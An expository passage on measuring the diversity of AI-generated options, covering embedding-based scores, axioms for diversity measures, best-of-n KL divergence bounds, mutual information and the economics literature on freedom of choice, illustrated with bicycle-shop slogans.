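*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) shows how much these choices matter in practice. The study examined 73 promotional homepages, each for a different business, that graduate students made by describing what they wanted in plain language to an AI coding tool. Their course strongly recommended Lovable but allowed other tools, and the grading rewarded designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". The study used the image model DINOv3 to compute an embedding of each homepage's screenshot. The average cosine between two sites was 0.23, and the typical site had a cosine of 0.49 with its closest neighbour.

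| What the calculation used | Measure | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Full homepages | Vendi, order 2 | 12.0 |
| Homepages cut off at 1,440 pixels | Vendi, order 2 | 16.3 |
| Top 720 pixels only | Vendi, order 2 | 24.2 |
| Visual archetypes | Hill number, order 1 | 8.0 |
| Visual archetypes | Hill number, order 2 | 6.0 |
| Colour palettes | Vendi, order 2 | 2.2 |

The archetypes come from a clustering program, which put 64 sites into six groups, such as pages with a grid of cards or a full-width photograph. The other nine sites fitted none of the groups, and the researchers counted each as a separate kind, which makes fifteen kinds at order 0. They also ran the program with 60 different settings and got between three and twelve groups, so they treat the six as a description rather than a finding. They prefer the figure of 12.0 because it needs no clustering.

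One method of estimating the sampling error gives a range of 9.1 to 15.0 for that figure. The higher scores for cropped pages suggest that much of the resemblance lies further down the page, although the researchers warn that cosines from different crops are not strictly comparable.

The choice of formula matters at least as much. An average cosine of 0.23 implies a Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 of about 4.2, roughly a third of the Vendi figure from the same embeddings. A second image model, SigLIP 2, which was trained to match images with text, gave an average cosine of 0.56, which would reduce the Leinster–Cobbold figure to 1.8. The two models' measures of how unusual each site was correlated only moderately (0.44). Boussioux and colleagues have not yet compared the cosines with human judgements, which they call the decisive check.

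They also compare the 12.0 designs with an effective number of 21.6 types of business, and conclude that the designs were far less varied than the businesses. But the two numbers were calculated differently. The 21.6 comes from sorting the businesses into 31 types and treating any two types as wholly different, whereas the 12.0 allows for partial resemblance. Sorting the designs into styles in the same way gives 6.0, but that comparison depends on having 31 narrow types of business and only six broad styles. Close pairs are firmer evidence of repetition, and 14 of the 73 sites had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with another site. However, AI may not have caused this repetition, because the students had the same lectures and assignment, and there was no comparison group of sites made without AI.

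### Rules that a measure should obey

Another way to choose a measure is to write down rules and see which measures obey them. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three rules for lists of a fixed length:

- *Monotonicity*: if some options become less similar and none become more similar, the score must rise.
- *Uniqueness*: replacing an exact copy with an option that is not yet on the list must raise the score.
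- *Continuity*: very small changes in similarity must not make the score jump.

None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfies all three. Mean pairwise distance violates uniqueness. With sixteen points in a square, placing four in each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, while spreading them evenly gives 0.71. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity also violates uniqueness, and the Vendi Score violates both uniqueness and monotonicity. This contradicts Pasarkar and Dieng, who write that the Vendi Scores satisfy the same axioms as the Hill numbers, including monotonicity.

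The Vendi Score violates monotonicity, but only slightly. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example, one of three points moves away from the other two and the score drops from 1.941 to 1.916. Their example includes a negative cosine, which is impossible if similarities must lie between 0 and 1. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with only positive similarities. One option stays at a distance of 1 from two others while the distance between those two grows from 1.76 to 1.99, and the score falls from 2.294 to 2.288. As the two move apart, the first option gets closer to lying exactly halfway between them, which it would at a distance of 2, so it adds less and less that they do not already cover. A discrepancy of this size matters when a program is maximising the score, but hardly matters when estimating selection bits.

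Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies both uniqueness and continuity, its score cannot depend on which options have copies. A list with nine copies of one slogan and one of another must score the same as a list with five of each. Every Hill number above order 0 gives these two lists different scores, so any continuous measure that matches such a Hill number on exact copies must violate uniqueness. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Each slogan's share of the list matters to someone who wants to know how evenly a model spreads its answers, but not to an owner who reads the whole list.

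Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three rules, which shows that the rules are compatible. For each possible group size, one measure finds the group of options whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up these products. Both measures are NP-hard, so no known method can calculate them quickly for large sets. But a list of ten slogans has only 1,013 groups of two or more, so a computer can check them all. The greater drawback is that the result is not an effective number. The three slogans score 1.1, and three wholly different ones would score 2 rather than 3.

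Ban and colleagues offer a measure that is an effective number and is much easier to calculate. It applies to options that are points in ordinary geometric space, as embeddings are. Each point gets a bell-shaped mound with a volume of 1, and the score is the total volume that the mounds cover together, counting overlaps once. Exact copies add nothing, and distant points add almost 1 each. For two points at distance r, the score is

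1 + r ÷ √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the width of the mounds. This measure obeys all three rules for points in space, and a randomised method can approximate it for large sets. Whether any quickly computable measure obeys the rules for arbitrary distances remains an open problem.

These rules govern how a measure uses the similarities it receives, so they don't protect against misleading similarities. Two ideas with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 0.77 apart as points. They count as 1.97 options with σ = 0.1 but as 1.36 with σ = 1, so choosing σ raises the calibration problem again.

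### Tests on data and on people

Su and colleagues took an experimental approach. In October 2026 they published a classification of 21 diversity measures that work on embeddings, along with a benchmark for comparing them. The literature they surveyed was confusing, with the name "Remote-Clique" referring to the sum of all distances in one paper and to their average in another. They divided the measures into four families:

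- Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, combine the distances between pairs.
- Geometry-based measures describe the shape of the cloud of points, for instance its volume.
- Distribution-based measures, including the Vendi Score, describe how the items spread out over the space, often by means of an entropy.
- Graph-based measures treat the items as a network. One example is the total length of the shortest network that connects them all.

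The benchmark tests whether a measure responds to variety, balance and disparity. For each component, the researchers built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changed. To increase variety, for example, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. Each dataset had 10,000 items, either artificial points or sentences from Wikipedia articles on known topics. A measure did well if its scores put the five datasets in the right order.

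Six measures ordered the datasets almost perfectly for all three components on the artificial points, but none did on real sentences. There, the correlation with the true order, averaged over the components, was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. The correlation for mean pairwise distance, a popular choice, fell to about half its value on artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi Score, to anyone without a particular component in mind. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. The tests did not include the Leinster–Cobbold diversity.

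This ranking is of limited use for counting the options on a short list, because a measure can order datasets perfectly and still give a count of three when there are ten ideas. Shrinking every distance by the same factor also leaves the Graph Entropy score unchanged, because for each item the measure divides the distances to all the others by their total before calculating an entropy. Ten paraphrases that are all equally close to one another therefore score the same as ten ideas that are all equally far apart. The benchmark did not expose this weakness because every dataset in it had at least ten distinct categories.

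Tevet and Berant (2021) compared diversity measures with human judgement in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowd workers to write sets of texts with high or low diversity, and checked whether the measures could tell the two apart. They also used sets that a model had generated at different temperatures. Su and colleagues cite their work as evidence that measures based on counting words and phrases capture only surface variation. Later researchers correlated scores with people's ratings of diversity, or replaced the people with a language model to save money. Using a language model makes the results depend on that model and its prompt.

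According to Su and colleagues, human ratings of diversity are expensive, practical only for small sets and open to influence from the quality of the writing. They leave to future work the question of how large a difference in score must be before people notice it. For a list of ten slogans, the owner can avoid the problem by sorting them by hand, which takes a few minutes and directly reflects what the owner considers the same idea. Sorting hundreds of options this way is impractical, but sorting a random sample of pairs by hand would still provide the judgements needed for calibration.

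## Choosing the best of repeated draws

Every measure so far describes one existing list. If the owner of the bicycle shop asked again, the model would write a different list, perhaps with other kinds of slogans. To measure how much the owner's choice changes the final slogan, we have to compare what the owner would pick from many such lists with what the model would write if nobody chose.

Suppose the owner asks for one slogan in each of n separate conversations, so that the draws are independent, and picks the one they like best. This is *best-of-n sampling*, and n is the nominal number of options. AI developers use it too, but they usually pick the best draw with a *reward model*, a program that predicts human preferences.

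Each kind has a probability p of appearing in a single draw and a probability q of ending up as the owner's pick. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities lies from the first:

KL divergence = sum of q × log2(q/p)

If the model writes about the neighbourhood in 5 percent of draws, but the owner picks such a slogan 40 percent of the time, choosing has made that kind of slogan eight times as likely, which is 3 bits. The KL divergence averages these bit values over the owner's picks. It is never negative, and is zero if choosing leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping p and q can change its value. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". It describes the owner's general way of choosing more than it describes any one pick, since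 q depends on what the owner would do with every list the model might produce.

### The best-of-n formula

Picking the best of ten slogans amounts to less than log2 10 = 3.32 bits. That figure, which OpenAI calls a naive but roughly correct guess, assumes that the best of ten is about a one-in-ten slogan. But 35 percent of the time, all ten draws miss the top tenth of the model's output, and the owner has to settle for a more ordinary slogan.

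We can derive the exact figure if we assume that the model never repeats itself and the owner never ranks two slogans equally. Each slogan has a percentile u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the model's output that the owner likes less. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its probability density at u is n × u^(n−1). The best of ten draws is therefore ten times as likely as a single draw to land at the very top of the scale, and about one fiftieth as likely to land in the middle. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the same density in a worked example where the outputs are numbers between 0 and 1.

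An unaided draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over the owner's picks. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the answer through waiting times. In natural logarithms, −log u for a single draw behaves like a random wait with a mean of 1. The best slogan has the highest u and therefore the shortest of n waits, which has a mean of 1/n. The result is

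KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In bits, the formula is log2 n − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n.

| Draws (n) | log2 n | Best-of-n formula, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |

The relative shortfall is largest for short lists. Choosing the better of two slogans gives only about a quarter of a bit, because the two are often both good or both poor.

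An owner with a fixed standard can do better for the same effort. If they keep asking until they get a slogan from the top tenth, they also need ten draws on average, but the result is always in the top tenth, and the KL divergence is the full 3.32 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this "rewind-and-repeat". Few people know how selective their standard is, but they can estimate it from the number of attempts. If the owner accepts the M-th slogan, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL divergence in nats on average, though a single run can be far off.

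For large n, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit of KL divergence from the original model. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats (14.4 bits) with reinforcement learning before results began to worsen. It estimates that best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

OpenAI gives the formula for distributions without point masses, where no single output has a probability above zero. Language models do not meet this condition, because each text they can write has a probability above zero. Several papers on language models nevertheless treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower.

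Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and a chooser who prefers 1. All n draws are 0 with probability 1/2^n, so with ten draws the chooser gets a 1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is 0.99 bits, about half the 2.02 bits given by the formula. More draws barely increase the divergence, because choosing can at most double the probability of a 1, which gives a divergence of one bit. The formula keeps growing with n and gives 8.5 bits for a thousand draws.

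In general, the ceiling on the KL divergence is log2(1/p), where p is the model's probability of producing the chooser's favourite. The divergence can approach this ceiling in stages as n grows. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five outputs, of which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are about equally common. The divergence levels off near 2 bits once the chooser can reliably get the best of the four common outputs, then climbs again toward the ceiling of 13.3 bits as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to turn up.

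On the percentile scale, each kind of slogan occupies a stretch as wide as its probability. The formula wrongly counts a pick near the top of a stretch as better than one near the bottom, even though all the slogans in a stretch are of the same kind. This error is small if every stretch is narrow, but if one kind takes up most of the scale, most of the supposed selection happens within that kind.

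Beirami and colleagues also limit how large the error can be:

formula − true KL divergence ≤ 2n(n − 1) ÷ D_2, in nats

Here D_2 is the Hill number of order 2, so 1/D_2 is the probability that two draws are of the same kind. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. The formula is nearly exact when draws rarely match.

With ten draws, the bound is 180/D_2. For a model with 10,000 equally likely kinds, the error is therefore at most 0.018 nats, or 0.026 bits. For the two-output model, the bound is 90 nats, which is useless because the error cannot exceed the formula's own value of 1.40 nats. This 180/D_2 bound is informative only if D_2 is above about 128, so it can be used to confirm that the formula is safe but seldom helps when a few kinds dominate.

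The error also appears in a real model. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on a post-trained, 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, using hand-picked prompts and automatic rules for choosing among the draws, such as preferring shorter answers. For prompts with little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already much too high at about 20 draws.

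### Two people with opposite tastes

Suppose the shares from the earlier list of twenty slogans are also the model's probabilities in each independent draw: 0.8 for quick repairs, 0.1 for saving money, and 0.05 each for the mechanics and the neighbourhood. The chance that a kind appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of kinds:

expected kinds = sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n

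*A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy* uses the same formula for the number of distinct viral sequences in a sample. In a set of ten slogans, the chances that each of the four kinds appears at least once are about 1, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.40, so the set contains 2.45 kinds on average. All ten slogans promise a quick repair in 11 percent of sets (0.8 to the tenth power). Twenty draws would raise the average to 3.16 kinds, and fifty would raise it to 3.84.

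The owner likes quick-repair slogans best, then those about saving money, the mechanics and the neighbourhood, in that order. A set of ten practically always contains a quick-repair slogan, so letting the owner choose from ten raises the probability of getting one from 0.8 to almost exactly 1. This increase amounts to log2(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits.

The owner's business partner ranks the four kinds in reverse order. The partner picks a quick-repair slogan only if all ten slogans are about quick repairs, which has probability 0.107. The probability that all ten are about either quick repairs or saving money is 0.9^10 = 0.349, so the partner picks a money-saving slogan with probability 0.349 − 0.107 = 0.241 (calculated before rounding). The same subtraction gives the other two rows.

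| Kind, from the partner's least to most favourite | Model's probability | Partner's probability | log2 of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repairs | 0.80 | 0.107 | −2.90 |
| Saving money | 0.10 | 0.241 | 1.27 |
| The mechanics | 0.05 | 0.250 | 2.32 |
| The neighbourhood | 0.05 | 0.401 | 3.00 |

The last column averages 1.78 bits when weighted by the partner's probabilities. The figure for a quick repair is negative because the partner ends up with a quick repair less often than an unaided draw would produce one. The best-of-n formula gives 2.02 bits for both people, which is only slightly too high for the partner, whose favourites are rare, but more than six times the true figure for the owner.

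In practice, nobody knows all the model's probabilities. Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate that needs only the probability ε of the option the person picked. It treats that option as the favourite and everything else as free of repeats:

estimate = (1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] ÷ ε)

Converting this to bits and averaging over the picks gives 0.32 for the owner and 1.83 for the partner, both close to the true values. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average is never below the true value. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random trials.

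### Why more selection can go with a worse result

The partner's choosing counts for more than five times as many bits as the owner's, even though the partner finds their favourite kind in only 40 percent of sets and the owner finds theirs in practically all of them. This is because KL divergence measures how far a person's choices move the result away from what the model usually proposes. The owner already likes what it usually proposes, while the partner prefers something less common and can choose only from what is on the list.

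Counting a tie as half a win, the owner's pick beats a single fresh draw 60 percent of the time, since most fresh draws are also quick-repair slogans and tie with it. The partner's pick wins 87 percent of the time, close to the maximum of n/(n + 1), or 91 percent, that Beirami and colleagues prove for ten draws. So choosing helps the partner far more, even though the partner ends up less satisfied.

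For one person with fixed tastes, more draws increase the KL divergence and improve the result. With 45 draws, the partner would find a neighbourhood slogan in 90 percent of sets, and the KL divergence would rise to 3.80 bits. When comparing different people or models, however, a high KL divergence can be a sign of a poor fit.

Post-training can make the fit much worse for someone with a minority taste. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates the theoretical optimum of RLHF when raters disagree. If 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and 20 percent the other, and the model started with no preference between them, a common training setting gives the majority answer a probability of 99.9999 percent. Only about one in 100,000 sets of ten draws would then include the minority answer. Picking an answer with a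 probability of about one in a million is worth 20 bits, but hardly anyone would get the chance. Real training stops short of this optimum.

A person can also use bits of selection on things that do not matter to them. A shop owner who always chose the slogan with the fewest letters would be selecting, but the shop might gain nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that some changes to a model's behaviour increase the KL divergence without improving the result by any standard, while a very small change in the right direction can matter a great deal. It therefore advises against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

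### When the draws are not independent

Independence is a reasonable assumption for repeated attempts at the same problem in separate conversations. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the dependence between such attempts and found it near zero. They also give a formula for an "effective number of samples", n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts. This number describes how precisely n attempts measure a model's accuracy, not how many options a person can choose from.

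Shared context can still make the draws more alike, for example if the owner's earlier messages sometimes steer the model towards local themes and sometimes away from them. Suppose each slogan has a 10 percent chance of being about the neighbourhood in half of all sessions and no chance in the other half. The average is still 5 percent, but the partner now finds a neighbourhood slogan in only 33 percent of sets of ten instead of 40 percent. Bay and Yearick prove that this kind of variation always lowers the chance of at least one success.

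Slogans from a single reply also depend on each other, but this can make them more varied. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) compared separate and successive draws in machine translation. When the model drew two translations separately, the second was an exact copy of the first about 90 percent of the time. When it could see its first translation, it almost never copied it, though it repeated itself more as the sequence grew. Translation allows far fewer good answers than slogan writing, so the 90 percent figure would not carry over, but seeing earlier slogans would probably still reduce copying.

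A program can also remove repeats and ask for replacements. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to produce 512 criticisms of each of ten research papers, and compared them with 178 known issues. With independent calls, only 656 of the 5,120 criticisms were distinct in meaning, and they covered 80 of the issues. Rejecting near-duplicates and telling the model which concerns to avoid raised coverage to 140, even though a smaller share of the criticisms matched any issue. This method also used about five times as many tokens.

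The best-of-n formula is no longer an upper bound for lists made this way. Suppose a program keeps asking until the list has exactly one slogan of each of the four kinds. The partner now gets a neighbourhood slogan every time, which is log2(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits away from an unaided draw, although a pick from four options can contribute at most 2 bits. The program contributes the other 2.32 bits by raising the probability of a neighbourhood slogan from 5 percent in a single draw to 25 percent in a blind pick from the list. For the owner, the program lowers the probability of a quick repair from 80 percent to 25 percent, a change of −1.68 bits. The owner's pick adds 2 bits, so the total is again 0.32. Attributing the whole distance from an unaided draw to the person therefore includes the program's effect on the list.

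### Inconsistent rankings, ties and near-duplicates

The calculations for the owner and the partner assume that each always follows a fixed ranking, but real choosers get tired, change their minds or skim. If the partner picked at random from half the lists, the KL divergence would fall from 1.78 bits to 0.49, well under half its original value, because the random picks would bring back many of the common slogans. A ranking may also depend on the rest of the list, as when someone wants whichever slogan stands out. This changes the exact probabilities, but for independent draws the best-of-n formula is still an upper bound on the divergence. A chooser can pick an option from a given group only when the list contains one, and best-of-n already picks the chooser's favourites from every list that has them.

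Mroueh extended the upper bound to people who rank some options equally, provided nothing else about the list affects how they break ties. If the partner liked the mechanics and the neighbourhood equally, the two would count as one kind with probability 0.1, and the KL divergence would fall only from 1.78 bits to 1.76. If the partner liked all four kinds equally, the divergence would be zero.

Near-duplicates matter much more, because the calculations treat two slogans of the same kind as exact repeats. A model that can phrase each promise in thousands of ways almost never repeats the exact wording. If the owner and the partner also have preferences among wordings within each kind, the formula applied to exact wordings is nearly exact for both, and each exerts about 2.02 bits of selection. The owner uses 0.32 bits to select the kind and 1.70 to select the wording, while the partner uses 1.78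 and 0.24. When the formula is applied to kinds alone, its error equals the bits that went into selecting the wording.

The general rule behind this split is the *data processing inequality*, under which merging options can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh derives the upper bound from this rule. If a person chose purely by rhythm, ignoring the promise, the divergence would still be 2.02 bits when measured over wordings. Measured over kinds, it would be zero, because quick repairs would make up 80 percent of the person's picks, the same share as in the model's output.

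How much near-duplicates can add depends on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined sets of 16 answers to mathematical word problems. The correct answers from post-trained models had a Vendi Score of only 1.3 to 1.6, compared with 1.7 for the base model, which had far fewer correct answers per set. Taking the most common of the 16 answers improved the accuracy of one post-trained reasoning model by 0.4 percent, while the base model gained 24 percent. Part of the difference is that the reasoning model was already right in 93 percent of single attempts, so it had little room to improve. Near-identical solutions are no great loss when a problem has one correct answer. They matter more to someone choosing a slogan, because there is no correct answer to converge on and people tend to like or dislike near-duplicates together.

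## Which differences matter to the person choosing

The figures for the owner and the partner depend on sorting slogans by selling point. To credit someone for a pick, we need to know which differences between the options that person could have a preference about.

### Preferences and outcomes

A pick expresses a preference only if a different preference would have led to a different pick. Suppose the owner wants a slogan about quick repairs, and the list has two that they can't tell apart or like equally. The owner will take one, but their preferences don't determine which. The second slogan made the list longer but added no selection, because it didn't give the owner a new way to get something they want.

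*Mutual information* puts a number on this dependence. If G is what the person wants and Y is what they end up with,

mutual information = entropy of Y − average entropy of Y once G is known

Suppose ten slogans reword two ideas, and the owner is equally likely to want either idea and picks among its wordings at random. The mutual information between the idea the owner wants and the slogan they pick is then 1 bit. This is the entropy of the pick minus its entropy once the wanted idea is known. Doubling the number of wordings of each idea would raise both entropies by 1 bit and leave the difference unchanged.

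In Shannon's terms, the preference is a message and the choice is the channel that carries it. A channel's *capacity* is the highest mutual information that any mix of messages could achieve. For this list, it is 1 bit. The actual mutual information may be lower. If nine owners in ten wanted the same idea, it would be only 0.47 bits, because an observer could usually guess the pick in advance.

Mutual information also separates a person's influence from a general departure from the model's usual output. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the owner or the partner picks from a fresh set of ten slogans. The KL divergences of their picks from the model's unaided output are 0.32 and 1.78 bits, which average 1.05 bits. The mutual information between who picks and which kind of slogan wins is 0.75 bits. The other 0.3 bits are the divergence of the two people's pooled picks from the model's unaided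 output.

Economists have used the same formula to measure freedom. In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) imagines a policy maker who compares institutions without knowing anyone's utilities. If the policy maker's judgements obey six axioms, the policy maker must measure freedom by the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes. Rommeswinkel limits one of the axioms because, under an unrestricted version, a bus passenger's choice between sitting and standing would rate no higher than a "trivial decision between standing and standing".

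### Seeing, caring and consequences

Two options can differ in ways the person can see, in ways the person cares about, and in their consequences. These differences often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and gets two patches that look alike. One has a hidden fault, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The programmer cares about the difference, but whichever patch they pick, the program works with probability one half. Choosing gives them no control over whether it works, so their choice carries 0 bits about that outcome. A test that exposes the fault raises the capacity to 1 bit. Yudkowsky's measure assigns 1 bit to anyone who ends up with the sound patch, whether they tested it or guessed.

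Capacity is the relevant figure here because nearly every programmer wants the sound patch. If the goal never varies, its mutual information with the outcome is zero, even after a perfect test. Capacity also accounts for what would have happened if the programmer had wanted the faulty patch, say as an exercise for students.

Information about the options can add more bits of control than it contains. Suppose a designer has saved 32 homepage designs in each of two folders, and every file in one folder is corrupted. Someone who has one attempt and doesn't know which folder works gets the design they want half the time, so they have 2.5 bits of control, half of log2 32. Learning which folder works takes 1 bit of information and doubles their control to 5 bits. Doubling the number of designs instead would add only half a bit.

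Plans present the opposite problem, because two that read quite differently can lead to the same results. A model might suggest that the owner clear a backlog of repairs by hiring a temporary mechanic or by paying the current staff overtime. If both plans cost the same, finish on the same day and produce equally good repairs, the choice doesn't affect any of those results. It does affect how tired the staff are, so an owner who cares about that is choosing between two different outcomes.

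Someone has to decide which outcomes count as different before applying the formula. Rommeswinkel treats this as a value judgement made outside the formula. In one example, a passenger can walk to work on time or arrive late after a bus has driven past, and a policy maker may or may not count the delay as a difference. The same problem arises with selection bits, so a figure for the plans is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it covers the plans themselves or their effects.

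Style can also be the only difference that matters. Suppose a shop owner has already decided to promise a quick repair and asks for ten ways to word it on the window. Sorting the ten by promise would give 0 bits, because they all make the same one, but the choice among wordings can carry up to 3.32 bits.

| Case | Can the person see the difference? | Do they care about it? | Do the consequences differ? | What the pick can carry |
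|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches, one with a hidden fault | No | Yes | Yes | 0 bits about whether the program works, or 1 bit after a test |
| Two plans with the same effects | Yes | No | No | 0 bits about the effects |
| Ten wordings of one promise, for a window | Yes | Yes | Yes, in how the sign reads | Up to 3.32 bits |
| Two promises the owner likes equally | Yes | No | Yes, if customers respond differently | 0 bits |

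In the last case, the choice may matter a great deal to the shop even though it expresses nothing about the owner. A slogan about thrift could bring in twice as many customers as one about speed. If the owner has no idea which would work better and flips a coin, chance determines which result the shop gets.

### What a choice is worth

Like Yudkowsky's measure, mutual information does not reflect the stakes. One could try to include worth in the bit count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines a method by the AI researcher John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximizing utility becomes equivalent to minimizing a description length in bits. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility, so doubling the utility scale also doubles the difference in bits. Reporting worth separately, in its own units, avoids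 this problem.

A simple model shows how repetition affects worth. Suppose the value of each slogan to the owner follows a normal distribution, and the values of any two slogans on a list have a correlation of r. We can split each value into a part that all the slogans share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers the whole list, so choosing cannot exploit it. The slogan's own part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r), measured in units of the standard deviation of the full value. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

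expected gain = √(1 − r) × e_n

where e_n is the expected value of the best of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Options (n) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

When ten slogans have a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best is worth 0.49 standard deviations, less than choosing the better of two independent slogans. It takes 17 slogans with that correlation to beat the independent pair, and about a million to match ten independent slogans.

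A second idea helps much more than further rewording. Suppose 90 percent of the variance in value comes from the idea and 10 percent from the wording. Ten wordings of one idea then give a gain of 0.49, while five wordings each of two independent ideas give about 0.92. Ten separate ideas with one wording each give 1.54.

Even independent options bring diminishing returns. A second option raises the expected gain by 0.56, but a tenth raises it by only 0.05. Simpson's *Definitions of Biodiversity and Measures of Its Value* finds the same general pattern in economic models that value biodiversity as a set of places to search for something useful.

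These gains also assume that the owner can recognise the best slogan. If the owner's estimates of the value unique to each slogan have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, the gain from ten slogans at r = 0.9 falls from 0.49 to 0.24. For the programmer with two untested patches, both the correlation and the gain are zero.

The r in this formula is the correlation between the proposals' values to a particular person, which can't be determined from the cosine similarity between their texts. Two patches may share almost every character but differ enormously in value. Two very different slogans may do equally well because both depend on whether people in the area own bicycles.

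### The debate about freedom of choice

Economists and philosophers faced the problem of near-identical options long before language models, when they tried to compare how much freedom different sets of options give a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms that look harmless:

- Any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
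- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them gives more freedom.

Together, these axioms imply that a set with more options always gives more freedom, and that sets of equal size give equal freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive" and gave a counterexample about transport. By the first axiom, a train alone and a blue car alone give equal freedom. Adding a red car to both must preserve the tie, so a train and a red car give no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, later writers responded either by bringing in preferences or by measuring how different the options are.

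#### Bringing in preferences

One way to use preferences is to count an option only if some reasonable person would choose it. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option *essential* if removing it would reduce freedom. When two options are exact copies, the owner loses nothing if either one disappears, so neither is essential, but if both disappear the idea is gone. If the test instead counts every option that comes top in somebody's ranking, two copies tied for first place both count. Puppe and Xu suggest using only rankings without ties, but for true duplicates that means either merging them first or inventing a person who prefers one to the other.

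Counting essential options can also produce a cycle. Suppose a list contains three weak slogans about speed, two about thrift and one excellent slogan about speed. Nobody would pick a weak speed slogan if the excellent one were available. The three weak slogans beat the two thrift slogans by three to two, and the thrift slogans beat the excellent one by two to one. But the excellent slogan beats the three weak ones, because none of them is essential when it is available. Puppe and Xu use an abstract version of this example to show that their ranking is consistent only in very restricted circumstances.

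#### Measuring the differences

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed dividing a set into the smallest number of groups whose members are all similar to one another. This gives two groups for the four slogans that ran from a quick repair to a free lunch, since each resembled only its neighbours. But the method classes pairs of options only as similar or not similar. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, a blue train and a red bus would give as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

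Using degrees of difference creates other problems. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built up the diversity of a set from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, each new member adds its distance from the nearest one already counted. For holidays of one, two and three weeks, counting in that order gives 1 + 1 = 2, but counting the one-week holiday, then the three-week, then the two-week gives 2 + 1 = 3. Every order gives the same total only if, among any three members, the two largest distances are equal, as they are in an evolutionary tree. Under Weitzman's more general formula, an option can add more diversity to a larger set than to a smaller one.

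Van Hees proved that the difficulty goes beyond this formula, because no ranking can satisfy three conditions together. The first is that all sets containing a single option tie. The second is that adding the same option to two tied sets favours the set it is further from. The third is that adding the same option to two unequal sets preserves the lead if it is equally far from both. Distance again means distance to the nearest member. For example, a one-week holiday alone ties with a four-week holiday alone. Adding a three-week holiday to both favours the one-week set, since three is further from one than from four. Adding a two-week holiday to both then preserves the lead, because its nearest neighbour is one week away in each set. So one, two and three weeks give more freedom than two, three and four. But adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives the opposite result, by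 the same reasoning.

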